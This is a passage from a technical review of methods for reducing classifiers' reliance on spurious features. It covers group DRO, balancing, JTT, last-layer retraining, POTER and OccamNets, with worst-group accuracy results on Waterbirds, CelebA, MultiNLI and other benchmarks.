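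Idrissi and colleagues put the simple methods to a harder test. They tried 50 random combinations of settings for each method on each dataset, trained five networks with each combination, and chose the best by worst-group accuracy on validation data. Besides the usual three datasets they used CivilComments, in which the task is to recognise toxic online comments and the spurious feature is whether a comment mentions a group such as women, Muslims or LGBT people. Their worst-group accuracies, in per cent, were:

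| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 85.5 | 79.7 | 67.6 | 61.3 |
| Resampling groups | 87.6 | 84.3 | 69.6 | 72.0 |
| Discarding down to the smallest group | 89.1 | 85.6 | 68.9 | 71.8 |
| Group DRO | 87.1 | 86.9 | 78.0 | 69.9 |

Group DRO has the highest average over the four datasets, but only because of MultiNLI. On the other three, discarding averages 82.2%, while resampling and group DRO both average 81.3%. In a statistical test, the three methods differed reliably only on MultiNLI. On Waterbirds, discarding leaves 224 of the 4,795 training images, but a pretrained network trained on those images did at least as well as group DRO with the full set.

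On Waterbirds, group DRO led ERM by 28 points in the comparison by Sagawa and colleagues but by less than two in this one. Both used the same type of network and selected models by worst-group validation accuracy, so the gap probably shrank because of the wider search over learning rates, penalties and batch sizes. Much of the apparent effect of the objective can therefore come from tuning. That tuning still used group labels, because computing worst-group accuracy on the validation data requires them.

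MultiNLI is an exception, since group DRO beat resampling on it in three separate experiments. Resampling scored 64.8% for Sagawa and colleagues, 69.6% for Idrissi and colleagues and 67.0% for Zhou and colleagues, while group DRO scored 77.7%, 78.0% and 77.9%. Resampling was never more than two points above ERM, and it was below ERM in two of the experiments. Zhou and colleagues found this gap even though they used a different language model and divided the data into nine groups instead of six.

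This is probably because a group's size is a poor guide to how much extra weight it needs in training. Sentence pairs with a negation word make up 7% of MultiNLI but fill three of the six groups, so resampling devotes half of training to them whether or not the network's loss on them is high. Sagawa and colleagues suspected that resampling overemphasised the rarest group to the detriment of the others. Group DRO, by contrast, gives a small group extra weight only while its loss is high.

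### How balancing can fail

Idrissi and colleagues report results from networks stopped when they performed best. In a simulation with a linear classifier and 1,200 noise features, they found that the stopping point mattered much more for resampling than for discarding majority examples. Both methods led the classifier to use the core feature, but with resampling, worst-group accuracy then declined as training continued. This agrees with the theoretical results on how loss weights lose their influence once a model can fit all its data.

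LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, found a similar decline in real networks. They balanced classes instead of groups, which requires no group labels. For example, they showed the network as many blond people as non-blond ones. They used standard settings and trained until the loss was close to zero. On CelebA and CivilComments, both resampling and reweighting eventually left worst-group accuracy no higher than without balancing. The researchers think the networks overfitted the rarest group in the smaller class, such as blond men, because training kept returning to the same few examples.

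Discarding examples from the larger class avoids that repetition, but whether it helps depends on which class contains the rare groups. In CelebA, the rare group, blond men, is in the smaller class. Cutting the non-blond class to the size of the blond class keeps all 1,387 blond men and raises their share of the training data from 0.9% to 2.9%. In Waterbirds, one of the rare groups, landbirds on water, is in the larger class. Cutting the landbirds by a factor of 3.3 leaves about 56 of the 184 landbirds on water and lowers their share from 3.8% to 2.5%. As expected from these shares, discarding examples improved worst-group accuracy on CelebA and lowered it on Waterbirds.

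LaBonte and colleagues therefore tried discarding only enough of the larger class to reduce the imbalance, for example to two to one, and resampling to remove the remaining imbalance. This combination beat each of the three methods used alone on Waterbirds and CivilComments, with worst-group accuracies of 81.1% and 77.6%. On CelebA, discarding alone was still best, at 74.1%.

These results differ from those of Idrissi and colleagues, who found that class resampling did better than class discarding on all four datasets, but the two teams measured performance differently. Idrissi and colleagues report each method's best performance when group labels guide the choice of settings and stopping point, while LaBonte and colleagues report performance when training runs to the end. The latter is closer to what a practitioner without a group-labelled validation set can expect.

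Correct group labels do not prevent the decline either. *Group Robustness Under the Microscope* (Zhang, 2025) balanced groups instead of classes, and worst-group accuracy dropped sharply during training on CelebA and CivilComments under both resampling and reweighting. On MultiNLI it dropped under reweighting. When training samples CelebA's four groups equally, each image of a blond man appears about 52 times as often as each image of a non-blond woman, so overfitting through repetition is at least as plausible here as with class balancing.

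Balancing also changes how network size affects worst-group accuracy. The earlier finding that larger networks can do worse on the worst group came from a linear model and from networks trained with reweighting. LaBonte and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained networks of many sizes and found that larger ones generally did better on the worst group, provided the balancing method suited the dataset. Gains reached 12 points among networks that fitted all their training data and 40 points among those that did not. Without balancing, or with an unsuitable method, larger networks did no better or did worse. On Waterbirds, Zhang reports a rise from 69.2% to 81.1% as the network grew from 3.4 to 88 million parameters.

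Even with the best class balancing, LaBonte and colleagues found that in nearly every run, the features of a minority group varied more along their main direction than those of the majority group in the same class. This may be one reason accuracy gaps between groups remain after balancing, although the group with the most variation did not always have the lowest accuracy.

### Groups that are wrong or too coarse

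The group methods above all assume that someone has divided the training data correctly. Sagawa and colleagues tested a mild violation of this assumption on CelebA. They withheld the gender labels and instead gave group DRO a related attribute, whether the person wears lipstick, along with four irrelevant ones (eyeglasses, smiling, double chin and oval face). Together with hair colour, these attributes produced 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy on the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% using the correct groups and 37.8% for ERM. A good proxy evidently preserves most of the benefit, even when irrelevant attributes are included.

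Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024) showed, in theory and in experiments, that noisy group annotations also undermine the simpler methods of discarding and reweighting data when only the last layer of the network is retrained.

Zhou and colleagues identified a worse kind of mistake, in which the groups mix examples so that no choice of group weights can break the spurious correlation. Take a label and a spurious feature that can each be 0 or 1, and two training groups of equal size:

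| Label and spurious feature | Share of group A | Share of group B |
|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | 25% | 50% |
| Both 1 | 50% | 25% |
| Label 1, feature 0 | 25% | 0% |
| Label 0, feature 1 | 0% | 25% |

The feature agrees with the label in 75% of group A and 75% of group B, so it also agrees in 75% of any weighted mixture of the two. Group DRO therefore cannot make the feature less useful by shifting weight between the groups. Giving group B more weight upweights its examples where the feature and label disagree, but it upweights those where they agree by the same factor.

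The researchers built a partition of this kind on CelebA. One group held most of the non-blond men and equal numbers of blond and non-blond women. The other held all the blond men, an equal number of non-blond men and the remaining non-blond women. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy, measured on the correct groups, fell from 86.1% to 42.9%, almost as low as ERM's 40.1%. The accuracy of resampling fell from 86.8% to 44.2%. On MultiNLI, a similar partition reduced group DRO's accuracy from 77.9% to 69.7%, slightly below ERM's.

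Zhou and colleagues designed those two partitions to cause problems, so the results show what can go wrong but not how often. Their third dataset is more realistic, consisting of tweets labelled as hateful, abusive, spam or normal. The spurious feature is the variety of English, which a separate classifier estimated. Grouping the tweets by both label and variety gave group DRO a worst-group accuracy of 56.0%. Grouping them by variety alone, as someone with demographic data might, gave 35.2%, about the same as ERM's 34.3%.

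Their remedy, group-conditional DRO, also weights individual examples within each group. It gives extra weight to the examples with the highest loss, and to a smaller fraction of examples in larger groups. With the settings they used on CelebA, about 3% of the first group and 7% of the second get ten times the weight they otherwise would within their group. That 7% is about 3,600 people, enough to include all 1,387 blond men if the network misclassifies them.

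With the bad partitions, this method reached 82.9% on CelebA, 75.3% on MultiNLI and 48.4% on the tweets. But its average accuracy on CelebA was 89.3%, more than six points below that of group DRO with the same partition, and its results on the tweets varied by almost seven points from run to run. The researchers also used the correct groups in the validation data to choose settings, so the experiments show that the method tolerates bad groups in training, but not that it works without any correct groups.

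### Features that nobody listed

The same arithmetic limits every experiment in which researchers supply the groups. Suppose the waterbird photographs in Waterbirds also tended to be darker than the others, and brightness agreed with the label in 90% of the images in each of the four groups. Any weighting of the groups would leave the agreement at 90%, so neither group DRO nor resampling would train the network to ignore brightness, however well they dealt with the background.

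Worst-group accuracy would not expose the problem either. If the test images had the same pattern, a network that relied on brightness would get about 90% right in every group, which is close to the best scores on this dataset. These experiments are good evidence that an objective can reduce reliance on a feature that someone has named and labelled, but they provide no evidence about robustness to other features. Sagawa and colleagues claim only that group DRO can prevent a model from learning spurious correlations specified in advance.

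Tuning hyperparameters for worst-group accuracy also depends on the list of groups. This tuning is easier than usual on Waterbirds because the validation set is balanced. Sagawa and colleagues warn that it would probably be harder and noisier with a validation set as skewed as the training data, as most real ones would be.

### Recent changes to the objective

Group DRO protects against changes in group proportions, but it assumes that each group will look the same in testing as in training. That is a strong assumption for a group of 56 photographs, where a few species may dominate by chance. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) therefore extends the worst case to include changes within groups.

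Its experiments use altered versions of Waterbirds, CelebA and a set of coloured handwritten digits, in which the make-up of a minority group differs between training and test. On Waterbirds, the species that appear differ. Most existing methods lost worst-group accuracy there, while the new objective kept it high and was also among the best methods on the unaltered datasets.

On Waterbirds, both group DRO and the new method scored higher on the altered test than on the original one, although the altered test should be harder. The paper traces this to three species that are mislabelled as waterbirds in the dataset, and it repeats the comparison with corrected labels because the labelling error could otherwise have been mistaken for robustness.

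Worst-group training can conflict with privacy. Differentially private training limits how much any one person's data can affect the finished network, usually by clipping each example's gradient to a maximum size and adding noise, while worst-group training increases the influence of the few examples in small groups. *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization* (2026) addresses this conflict by adjusting both how training samples the groups and how it clips their gradients.

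## Experiments with few or no group labels

Labelling the background of every training image is expensive, and someone must first suspect that the background matters. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to get the benefit of worst-group training with fewer group labels. These methods all need another source of information, because inputs and class labels alone cannot show which feature is spurious. Some infer the groups from the behaviour of a first model, while others learn them from a small set of examples with group labels, usually the validation data.

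### How methods infer the groups

The method in *Just Train Twice*, known as JTT, uses a first model's mistakes:

1. Train a network with ERM for a limited number of passes and list the training examples it gets wrong.
2. Train a second network on the same data, but include each listed example many times in every pass and all other examples once.

On Waterbirds, JTT worked well when the first stage lasted 40 to 60 passes and worse when it was much shorter or longer.

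The JTT paper then checked the list against the training group labels, which the method itself ignores. On Waterbirds, the list contained 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land. The published rates imply a list of about 257 images, including about 69 landbirds on water and 136 waterbirds on water. Minority examples made up about 46% of the list, well below the 72% that the theoretical formula gives for a first model that errs on 2% of majority examples.

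The largest group on the list was waterbirds on water, a majority group, probably because waterbirds on either background make up only 23% of the training set. On CelebA, by the same calculation, about three quarters of the listed faces were blond women. JTT therefore also partly balances the classes, which contributes to its success. When the researchers removed the waterbirds on water from the list, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7%. Swapping each listed image for a random one from the same group left accuracy almost unchanged at 86%, so the mix of groups mattered more than the particular images.

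Keeping the list fixed for longer also helped. Worst-group accuracy was 88.6% when the list was updated every 50 passes, but 77.1% when it was updated every 10. Frequent updates may explain the weaker results of CVaR DRO, an older method that focuses at every step on the examples with the highest current loss. It reached 75.9% on Waterbirds, and at some points in training its high-loss set included only about 20% of the worst group.

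GEORGE (Sohoni et al., 2020) infers groups from a first model's features instead of its mistakes. According to Garg and colleagues, it trains a network with ERM, clusters the network's features to estimate subclasses within the labelled classes, and uses these subclasses as the groups for robust training. If the network has learned to detect backgrounds, waterbirds on land should form a separate cluster from waterbirds on water, even where the network classifies both correctly. But clusters can also reflect pose, lighting or anything else the features represent.

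EIIL, the method of *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, searches directly for a harmful split. It freezes a first model $f$ and gives each training example a probability $q_i(e)$ of belonging to each of two artificial environments $e$. It then measures how far the model is from being equally well suited to both. To do this, it multiplies the model's outputs by a scale $s$ and asks how fast each environment's loss would change if $s$ moved away from 1. The best split is the one with the steepest slopes:

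$$\max_{q}\;\sum_{e}\left(\frac{\partial}{\partial s}\,\frac1n\sum_{i} q_i(e)\,\ell\big(s f(x_i),y_i\big)\Big|_{s=1}\right)^{2}$$

Suppose the first model relies on the background. More confident predictions would lower its loss on images where the background matches the bird, and less confident predictions would lower it on images where the two conflict. The slopes of the loss with respect to confidence therefore cancel out when one environment mixes both kinds of image, so the search separates them. EIIL then passes the environments to group DRO, or to a method that trains a new network to keep the slopes small in every environment.

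A small set of group labels allows a more direct approach. Spread Spurious Attribute (SSA), which *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness* (2022) summarises, trains a first model on the labelled set to predict groups, then uses group DRO to train a second model with the predicted groups. PG-DRO, by Ghosal and Li, is similar but keeps the predictions as probabilities. If a waterbird's background is land with probability 0.7, the image counts 0.7 towards the waterbirds on land and 0.3 towards the waterbirds on water, so an uncertain guess does less damage than a wrong label. Both methods need an extra stage of training, as Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*.

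### When mistakes do not mark the minority

Mislabelled examples are a serious problem for any method that relies on a first model's mistakes. Suppose the first model for Waterbirds uses only the background, the ideal case for JTT, but 10% of the training labels are wrong. Its predictions then disagree with the labels on about 456 mislabelled majority images and 216 correctly labelled minority images. Only the minority images, 32% of the total, are the kind JTT is meant to upweight. With 30% of the labels wrong, that share drops to 11%, and the second stage mostly upweights mislabelled images.

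Jo and colleagues tested the effect by flipping training labels at random. Besides group DRO, they ran AFR, which refits a network's last layer with more weight on high-loss examples, and KNN-RAD, which first corrects labels by comparing each example with its neighbours. Their own method, POTER, does not use mistakes or losses to choose examples. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

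| Method | Waterbirds, no flips | Waterbirds, 30% flipped | CelebA, no flips | CelebA, 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 90.6 | 52.2 | 89.3 | 54.8 |
| AFR | 88.3 | 52.9 | 80.9 | 58.8 |
| KNN-RAD | 91.0 | 68.9 | 83.9 | 70.2 |
| POTER | 90.9 | 85.3 | 90.4 | 78.2 |

Group DRO collapsed even though it had group labels for the training data, so the problem is not limited to methods that guess the groups. Group DRO gives more weight to groups with a high loss, and false labels keep the loss high. If the groups are defined by the recorded labels, a 10% error rate would also add about 350 mislabelled landbirds to the smallest group, which would have only about 50 real waterbirds. SSA and other methods that run group DRO on inferred groups probably have the same weakness.

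POTER starts from a reference set of validation images, drawn mainly from the minority groups and correctly labelled. Within each class, it calculates the cheapest way to turn the training distribution into the reference distribution, where the cost of matching two images is the squared distance between their features in a pretrained network. This calculation gives each training example a number $f_i$, which measures how much the total cost would rise if the example counted for more. The example's weight in training is then proportional to

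$$e^{-f_i/\tau},$$

where $\tau$ controls how unequal the weights are. A landbird on land with the false label "waterbird" is compared with real waterbirds on land, which it does not resemble, so it gets a low weight. On the unaltered Waterbirds data, the average weight was 10.2 for waterbirds on land and 0.3 for landbirds on land.

When Jo and colleagues flipped labels only in the minority groups, KNN-RAD's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 88.1% with 10% of those labels flipped to 7.5% with 60%. At 60%, most minority images carry the label that matches their background, so an image's neighbours tend to have the same wrong label. POTER still reached 78.3%, but its reference set contains correctly labelled minority images, and the main comparison includes no method that simply refits a last layer on that set. The experiment is therefore better evidence for the value of a small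 trusted set than for optimal transport in particular.

A network's mistakes also stop identifying minority examples if it learns the spurious feature later than the core one. At least one newer benchmark is designed to create this situation. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that their sorting of examples into easy and hard fails if minority examples are easy to learn. *Let Samples Speak* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of coloured digits, where a method that treats simple features as spurious works when the task is to name the digit but fails when the task is to name the colour. The inventors of JTT wrote that they did not know why early-stopped networks so consistently relied on the spurious feature in their four datasets.

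### Refitting only the last layer

If a trained backbone already represents the core feature, there may be no need to infer groups for the whole training set. This is the idea behind deep feature reweighting (DFR), the method of Kirichenko and colleagues. It works as follows:

1. Train a network normally with ERM, without group labels.
2. Freeze the backbone and discard the last layer.
3. Take a small set of group-labelled images and cut every group down to the size of the smallest.
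4. Fit a new last layer to the features of these images by logistic regression, with a penalty that pushes the weights on unhelpful features to zero.

The researchers repeated the last two steps with ten random selections and averaged the results. Their balanced sets came from the validation data and contained only 532 images for Waterbirds and 728 for CelebA. Even so, worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA, about as high as with group DRO, which needs group labels for all the training data.

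The balanced set should consist of images the backbone did not train on. In the results Jo and colleagues list, a version of DFR that reuses training images reaches 90.2% on Waterbirds but only 80.7% on CelebA. A likely reason is that the network has partly memorised its training images, so their features do not represent those of new images well.

The grey-background experiment is the first piece of evidence that ordinary training learns the core feature. Ordinary networks reached 93.7% worst-group accuracy, compared with 94.7% for networks trained on balanced data and 95.5% for networks trained on grey backgrounds from the start. The spurious correlation had therefore only slightly reduced the backbone's ability to recognise birds.

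Pretraining could explain that result, so Kirichenko and colleagues also trained smaller networks from scratch on images with two halves. The top half showed a handwritten zero or one, a spurious feature that is easy to learn. The bottom half showed the core feature, which was a seven or a nine in one dataset, a coat or a dress in another, and a car or a truck in the third. When the top digit always matched the class of the bottom image in training, the networks scored 0% on the worst group, as Shah and colleagues had found.

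To find out what the networks had learned, the researchers fitted a logistic regression to the frozen features, using group-balanced data. Blanking out the top half of the image at test time would have been inconclusive, because an empty area looks more like a one than a zero and could still affect the prediction. With the new last layer, networks that had scored 0% recognised the sevens and nines, and the coats and dresses, with high accuracy. The backbone therefore still represented the complex feature, even though the networks ignored it when predicting, as Shah and colleagues had claimed.

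Cars and trucks were the exception. When the halves always agreed, refitting could not recover the core feature well. With agreement of 99% or 95%, it came close to the accuracy of a network trained on the core feature alone. Last-layer retraining had trouble only when the training data contained no counterexamples and the core feature was much harder to learn than the spurious one. In another test, on images whose shape and texture point to different objects, a standard network chose the object that matched the shape 21.4% of the time. Refitting its last layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, but training the whole network on such images raised it to 81.4%. The features in a standard backbone are therefore sometimes too weak for last-layer retraining to replace training the whole network.

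The last layer may also lack some information that earlier layers contain. *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky, 2024) fits the new classifier to selected features from all layers and reports significant improvements in worst-group accuracy on several standard benchmarks. This supports the claim that ordinary training learns core features, but it does not support the assumption that the last layer contains all of them.

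### Contrast, clusters and generated images

Several methods use inferred groups to change the features themselves. Like JTT, Correct-n-Contrast (CnC, 2022) first trains a model with ERM. It then trains a second network to give similar features to examples that share a label but received different predictions from the first model. This should make the representation of a waterbird depend less on its background.

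Li and colleagues look for the minority in the feature space of an ordinary network. They average the features of each class to find its centre, and treat an example as minority if it lies closer to the centre of another class than to its own. In their simplified model with two classes, this rule separates the groups exactly when

$$(2\rho-1)\,B^2>1,$$

where $\rho$ is the probability that the spurious feature agrees with the label and $B$ is its strength relative to the core feature. At 95% agreement, the spurious feature needs to be only about 5% stronger than the core feature. If it is weaker than that, the rule finds no minority examples.

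The method, called NSF, averages the centres of the two inferred groups with equal weight to estimate where the class would lie without the correlation. It then rescales each feature to move the examples towards this point, and fits a new classifier to equal numbers of inferred majority and minority examples. On Waterbirds, ordinary training gave a worst-group accuracy of 72.6%. Rescaling alone raised it to 87.9%, balanced sampling alone to 86.9%, and both together to 91.4%. Worst-group accuracy was only 74.0% when the researchers replaced the inferred groups with random ones, so the improvement depended on inferring the groups well.

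However, NSF learns its rescaling from the validation images, so on Waterbirds it benefits from their artificial balance of backgrounds. CelebA, where NSF reached 84.3%, is a better test because blond men are as rare in its validation set as in its training set. In a further CelebA experiment, the researchers swapped the two attributes, making gender the target and hair colour the spurious feature. Worst-group accuracy was already 90.6%, which left little room for improvement, but NSF raised it to 92.4% while average accuracy fell by 2.8 points.

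*SAGE* (Luo, Zhao and Liu, 2026) clusters the training images of each class by their features in CLIP, a network pretrained on images and text, and teaches an image generator a separate code word for each cluster. The generator then produces as many new images as the training set contains, favouring rare clusters, and a classifier trains on the old and new images together. Finally, the generator makes a second set with equal numbers from each cluster (after near-duplicates are merged), which replaces the group-labelled set in DFR.

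The experiments test these steps separately. Adding training images from an unmodified generator lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 73.2% to 70.5%, while adding the same number of targeted images raised it to 77.5%. On CelebA, accuracy went from 44.6% to 44.1% with unmodified images and to 49.8% with targeted ones. Refitting the last layer on generated images raised accuracy much more, to as much as 88.6% on Waterbirds and 82.6% on CelebA, even without the extra training images. Most of SAGE's benefit therefore comes from DFR, with generated images replacing the labelled set.

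Luo and colleagues' comparison on CelebA shows that generated images can work, but not that they are better than real ones. The generated set did far better than real group-labelled images, which gave only 62.8%. However, Luo and colleagues fitted the last layer once, without the penalty and repeated selections that Kirichenko and colleagues used to reach 88.3% with real images.

### The results and the labels behind them

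The next table gives worst-group and average accuracy in per cent. It includes ExMap, which clusters heatmaps of the image regions that influence a network's predictions. "Tuning" means researchers used validation group labels only to choose settings. The last column marks results that a paper quotes from other work.

| Method | Group labels in training | Group labels in validation | Waterbirds, worst / average | CelebA, worst / average | Source of the figures |
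|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | none | none | 74.9 / 98.1 | 46.9 / 95.3 | run by Kirichenko and colleagues |
| GEORGE | none | none | 76.2 / 95.7 | 53.7 / 94.6 | earlier work, quoted by Garg and colleagues |
| ExMap | none | none | 92.5 / 96.0 | 84.4 / 91.8 | earlier work, quoted by Garg and colleagues |
| NSF | none | none, but fitted to the images | 91.1 / 95.7 | 84.3 / 88.7 | run by Li and colleagues |
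| SAGE | none | none | 89.5 / 93.5 | 85.7 / 90.1 | run by Luo and colleagues |
| JTT | none | tuning | 86.7 / 93.3 | 81.1 / 88.0 | run by *Just Train Twice* |
| EIIL | none | tuning | 87.3 / 93.1 | 81.3 / 89.5 | earlier work, quoted by Garg and colleagues |
| CnC | none | tuning | 88.5 / 90.9 | 88.8 / 89.9 | its own paper, quoted by Luo and colleagues |
| AFR | none | tuning | 90.4 / 94.2 | 82.0 / 91.3 | listed by Jo and colleagues |
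| SSA | none | fitting and tuning | 89.0 / 92.2 | 89.8 / 92.8 | listed by Jo and colleagues |
| DFR | none | fitting and tuning | 92.9 / 94.2 | 88.3 / 91.3 | run by Kirichenko and colleagues |
| POTER | none | fitting and tuning | 90.9 / 92.7 | 90.4 / 91.2 | run by Jo and colleagues |
| Group DRO | all | tuning | 91.4 / 93.5 | 88.9 / 92.9 | listed by *Just Train Twice* |

These figures come from different laboratories with different tuning, so gaps of a few points mean little. Still, on CelebA, though not on Waterbirds, methods that train some component on group-labelled validation images reach 88% to 90% worst-group accuracy, while methods without any group labels stay below 86%. GEORGE is far behind the rest on CelebA, which suggests that its clusters often fail to isolate the blond men.

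The word "tuning" conceals a large effect. Luo and colleagues list JTT on CelebA twice, at 81.1% with validation group labels and at 40.6% without them. Both figures go back to *Just Train Twice*, where the researchers selected settings once by worst-group accuracy on the validation set and once by average accuracy:

| Method | Waterbirds, selected by worst group | Waterbirds, selected by average | CelebA, selected by worst group | CelebA, selected by average |
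|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR DRO | 75.9 | 62.0 | 64.4 | 36.1 |
| Learning from Failure | 78.0 | 44.1 | 77.2 | 24.4 |
| JTT | 86.7 | 62.5 | 81.1 | 40.6 |

Learning from Failure trains a deliberately biased network alongside a second one, whose training gives more weight to examples on which the biased network does poorly. With selection by average accuracy, all three methods scored below the ERM networks in the previous table on both datasets. The training procedure was the same with either selection method, so the methods' success depended on the group labels in the validation set. Selecting by average accuracy typically led to longer training and weaker penalties on large parameters, and under these conditions extra weight on rare examples loses its effect.

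Papers do not always report this dependence correctly. Li and colleagues list JTT's 81.1% in a table that marks JTT as using no group labels, even in validation. Their own method appears to beat JTT by about three points on CelebA, but the lead would be almost 44 points if JTT also had no group labels. Luo and colleagues list the same average accuracy, 88.0%, with both of JTT's CelebA results, but it probably belongs only to the higher result, since the two networks were selected in different ways.

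Tuning can work with few labels. JTT still reached 86.9% on Waterbirds with a tenth of the validation set (119 images), though it fell to 76.0% with half as many. On CelebA, a twentieth of the validation set (993 images) was enough. But even a few labels require someone to know what the spurious feature is. Kirichenko and colleagues recommend using such labels to fit part of the model, not just to choose its settings. Results on CelebA support this advice, since DFR scored about seven points higher than JTT with labels from the same validation set.

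### Choosing a model without group labels

To need no group labels at all, a method must also choose its settings and stopping point without them. Garg and colleagues replace the real groups with inferred ones. After two rounds of training, their network has an easy and a hard output for each class, or four in all on Waterbirds. They sort the validation images by the output the network selects and use the lowest accuracy among these sets as the score. They stop adding rounds when the score falls clearly below the best so far. For a best score of 85% in a set of 130 images, this means a drop of more than six points.

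They report that the score closely followed true worst-group accuracy on their benchmarks, but it is not guaranteed to. The sets depend on the network's own predictions, so confident mistakes can end up in a large set where they barely lower the accuracy. If the network put all 182 blond men in CelebA's validation set into the easy "not blond" set, along with the 8,276 men who are not blond, accuracy in that set would still be 98%, even though accuracy on blond men would be zero.

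XRM, a 2024 method that Garg and colleagues also describe, makes the inferred groups less dependent on the network under evaluation. It trains two networks on separate halves of the training data and infers groups from the confident mistakes each makes on the other's half, which it has not memorised. XRM still assumes that mistakes indicate minority-group examples, so wrong labels or a spurious feature learned late could distort both training and model selection.

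SAGE uses a generated set instead of relying on mistakes, but this adds settings, such as the number of images to generate per cluster. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 84.1% with 8 images per cluster, 88.6% with 12 and 85.9% with 16. Without group labels, users can't directly tell which setting is best. SAGE needs no group labels from the user, but it depends on CLIP and an image generator, both trained on large outside collections, to separate and draw the relevant backgrounds. These models must already represent the spurious feature.

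## Experiments on early exits, gates and restricted image regions

Methods that infer groups have to find the minority examples first. A network designed to make the spurious feature harder to use could avoid that step. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2022) describe *OccamNets* as the first work to explore this approach to dataset bias. They named their networks after Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations, and built them to predict from as few layers and as little of the image as possible. Training needs no group labels, but they tuned settings on validation images without the spurious correlation.

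### How OccamNets work

An ordinary ResNet-18 passes every image through four blocks of layers and predicts from the last one. An OccamNet has an exit after each block. Each exit treats the image as a grid of cells, scores every class in every cell to produce a class activation map, and averages the scores over the cells to make its prediction. A small gate at each exit estimates the probability that the image can stop there. During training, every image goes through the whole network. At test time, an image leaves at the first usable exit whose gate outputs at least 0.5.

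Training minimises the sum of three losses:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{output}}+0.1\,\mathcal L_{\text{region}}+\mathcal L_{\text{gate}}$$

The output loss adds up the ordinary classification losses of the four exits, with a different weight for each image and exit:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{output}}=\sum_{j=0}^{3}W_j\,\ell(\hat y_j,y),\qquad W_0=p_0^{3},\qquad W_j=1.1-g_{j-1}\ \text{ for } j>0$$

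Here $p_0$ is the probability that exit 0 gives to the correct class, and $g_{j-1}$ is the score of the previous gate. Exit 0 is used only in training, where it gives more weight to images it already classifies correctly, to push it towards easy features. Later exits give more weight to images that earlier exits have not settled. An image that the previous gate scores at 0.1 counts five times as much as one it scores at 0.9.

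The region loss applies to cells where the correct class scores below its average for the image:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{region}}=\sum_{l:\;c^l_y<\bar c_y}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(c^l\,\|\,u\big)$$

Here $c^l$ is the list of class probabilities in cell $l$, $c^l_y$ is the probability of the correct class there, and $\bar c_y$ is the average of $c^l_y$ over all cells. The divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far $c^l$ is from the uniform distribution $u$. If the correct class has probabilities 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1 in four cells, the average is 0.4, so the loss pushes the last two cells towards $u$ and does not apply to the other two.

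The gate loss trains each gate to predict whether its exit is right. The target $t_i$ for image $i$ is 1 if the exit classifies it correctly and 0 otherwise:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{gate}}=\sum_{k\in\{0,1\}}\frac{1}{\sqrt{N_k}}\sum_{i:\;t_i=k}\mathrm{BCE}(t_i,g_i)$$

BCE is the usual loss for yes-or-no predictions, and $N_k$ is the number of images with target $k$. With 100 correct images and 4 incorrect ones, each incorrect image counts five times as much as a correct one. If the network fit all its training data, the gates would have no examples of when to continue, so the researchers stop updating a gate's targets once its exit reaches a set training accuracy. The gate loss changes only the gates, so they influence the rest of the network only through the weights $W_j$.

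### Results on three datasets

The task in Biased MNIST is to identify a handwritten digit placed somewhere on a five-by-five grid. Shrestha and colleagues list six spurious factors: the digit's size, the digit's colour, the type of background texture, the texture's colour, the letters that appear alongside the digit, and the letters' colour. Li, Vo and Nakayama (2023) list seven in *Partition-and-Debias*, adding the digit's position, and *Discover and Mitigate Unknown Biases with Debiasing Alternate Networks* (2022) also lists seven.

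The dataset comes from *Are Bias Mitigation Techniques for Deep Learning Effective?* (2021). Each of its six factors has ten possible values, and in the original version each factor takes the value paired with the digit 70% of the time. Shrestha and colleagues raised this to 95%. If the factors vary independently, about 26% of the training images in their version break at least one pairing. In the test set, each factor matches the digit 10% of the time, as it would by chance.

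COCO-on-Places shows objects from nine classes against backgrounds associated with each class in training, such as birds in front of trees. The main test uses backgrounds that appeared in training but were not associated with the object shown. BAR (Biased Action Recognition) has 1,941 training photographs of six actions, all in typical places, such as climbing on rock. Its test photographs show the same actions in other places, such as climbing on snow.

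The table gives test accuracy in per cent from the original experiments and from a rerun by Li, Vo and Nakayama. They added two datasets with a 95% correlation. One contains faces to be classified as young or old, with gender and glasses as spurious features, and the other contains chest X-rays from two sources.

| Dataset | Experiment | Ordinary ResNet-18 | OccamNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased MNIST | Shrestha and colleagues | 36.8 | 65.0 |
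| COCO-on-Places | Shrestha and colleagues | 35.6 | 43.4 |
| BAR | Shrestha and colleagues | 51.3 | 52.6 |
| Biased MNIST | Li, Vo and Nakayama | 53.9 | 66.9 |
| BAR | Li, Vo and Nakayama | 51.9 | 52.6 |
| Faces | Li, Vo and Nakayama | 74.3 | 68.2 |
| Chest X-rays | Li, Vo and Nakayama | 56.8 | 52.2 |

In the original experiments, the gain on BAR was smaller than the variation between runs, but the gains on the other two datasets were well above it. The OccamNet had fewer parameters than the ResNet-18, and a version with about as many parameters as the ResNet-18 did slightly better than the smaller one. The design also helped two other image networks on Biased MNIST, raising EfficientNet-B2 from 34.4% to 59.2% and MobileNet-v3 from 40.4% to 49.9%. On COCO-on-Places, it scored only 0.9 points lower when the test backgrounds matched those in training, and 2.6 points higher on backgrounds the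 network had never seen.

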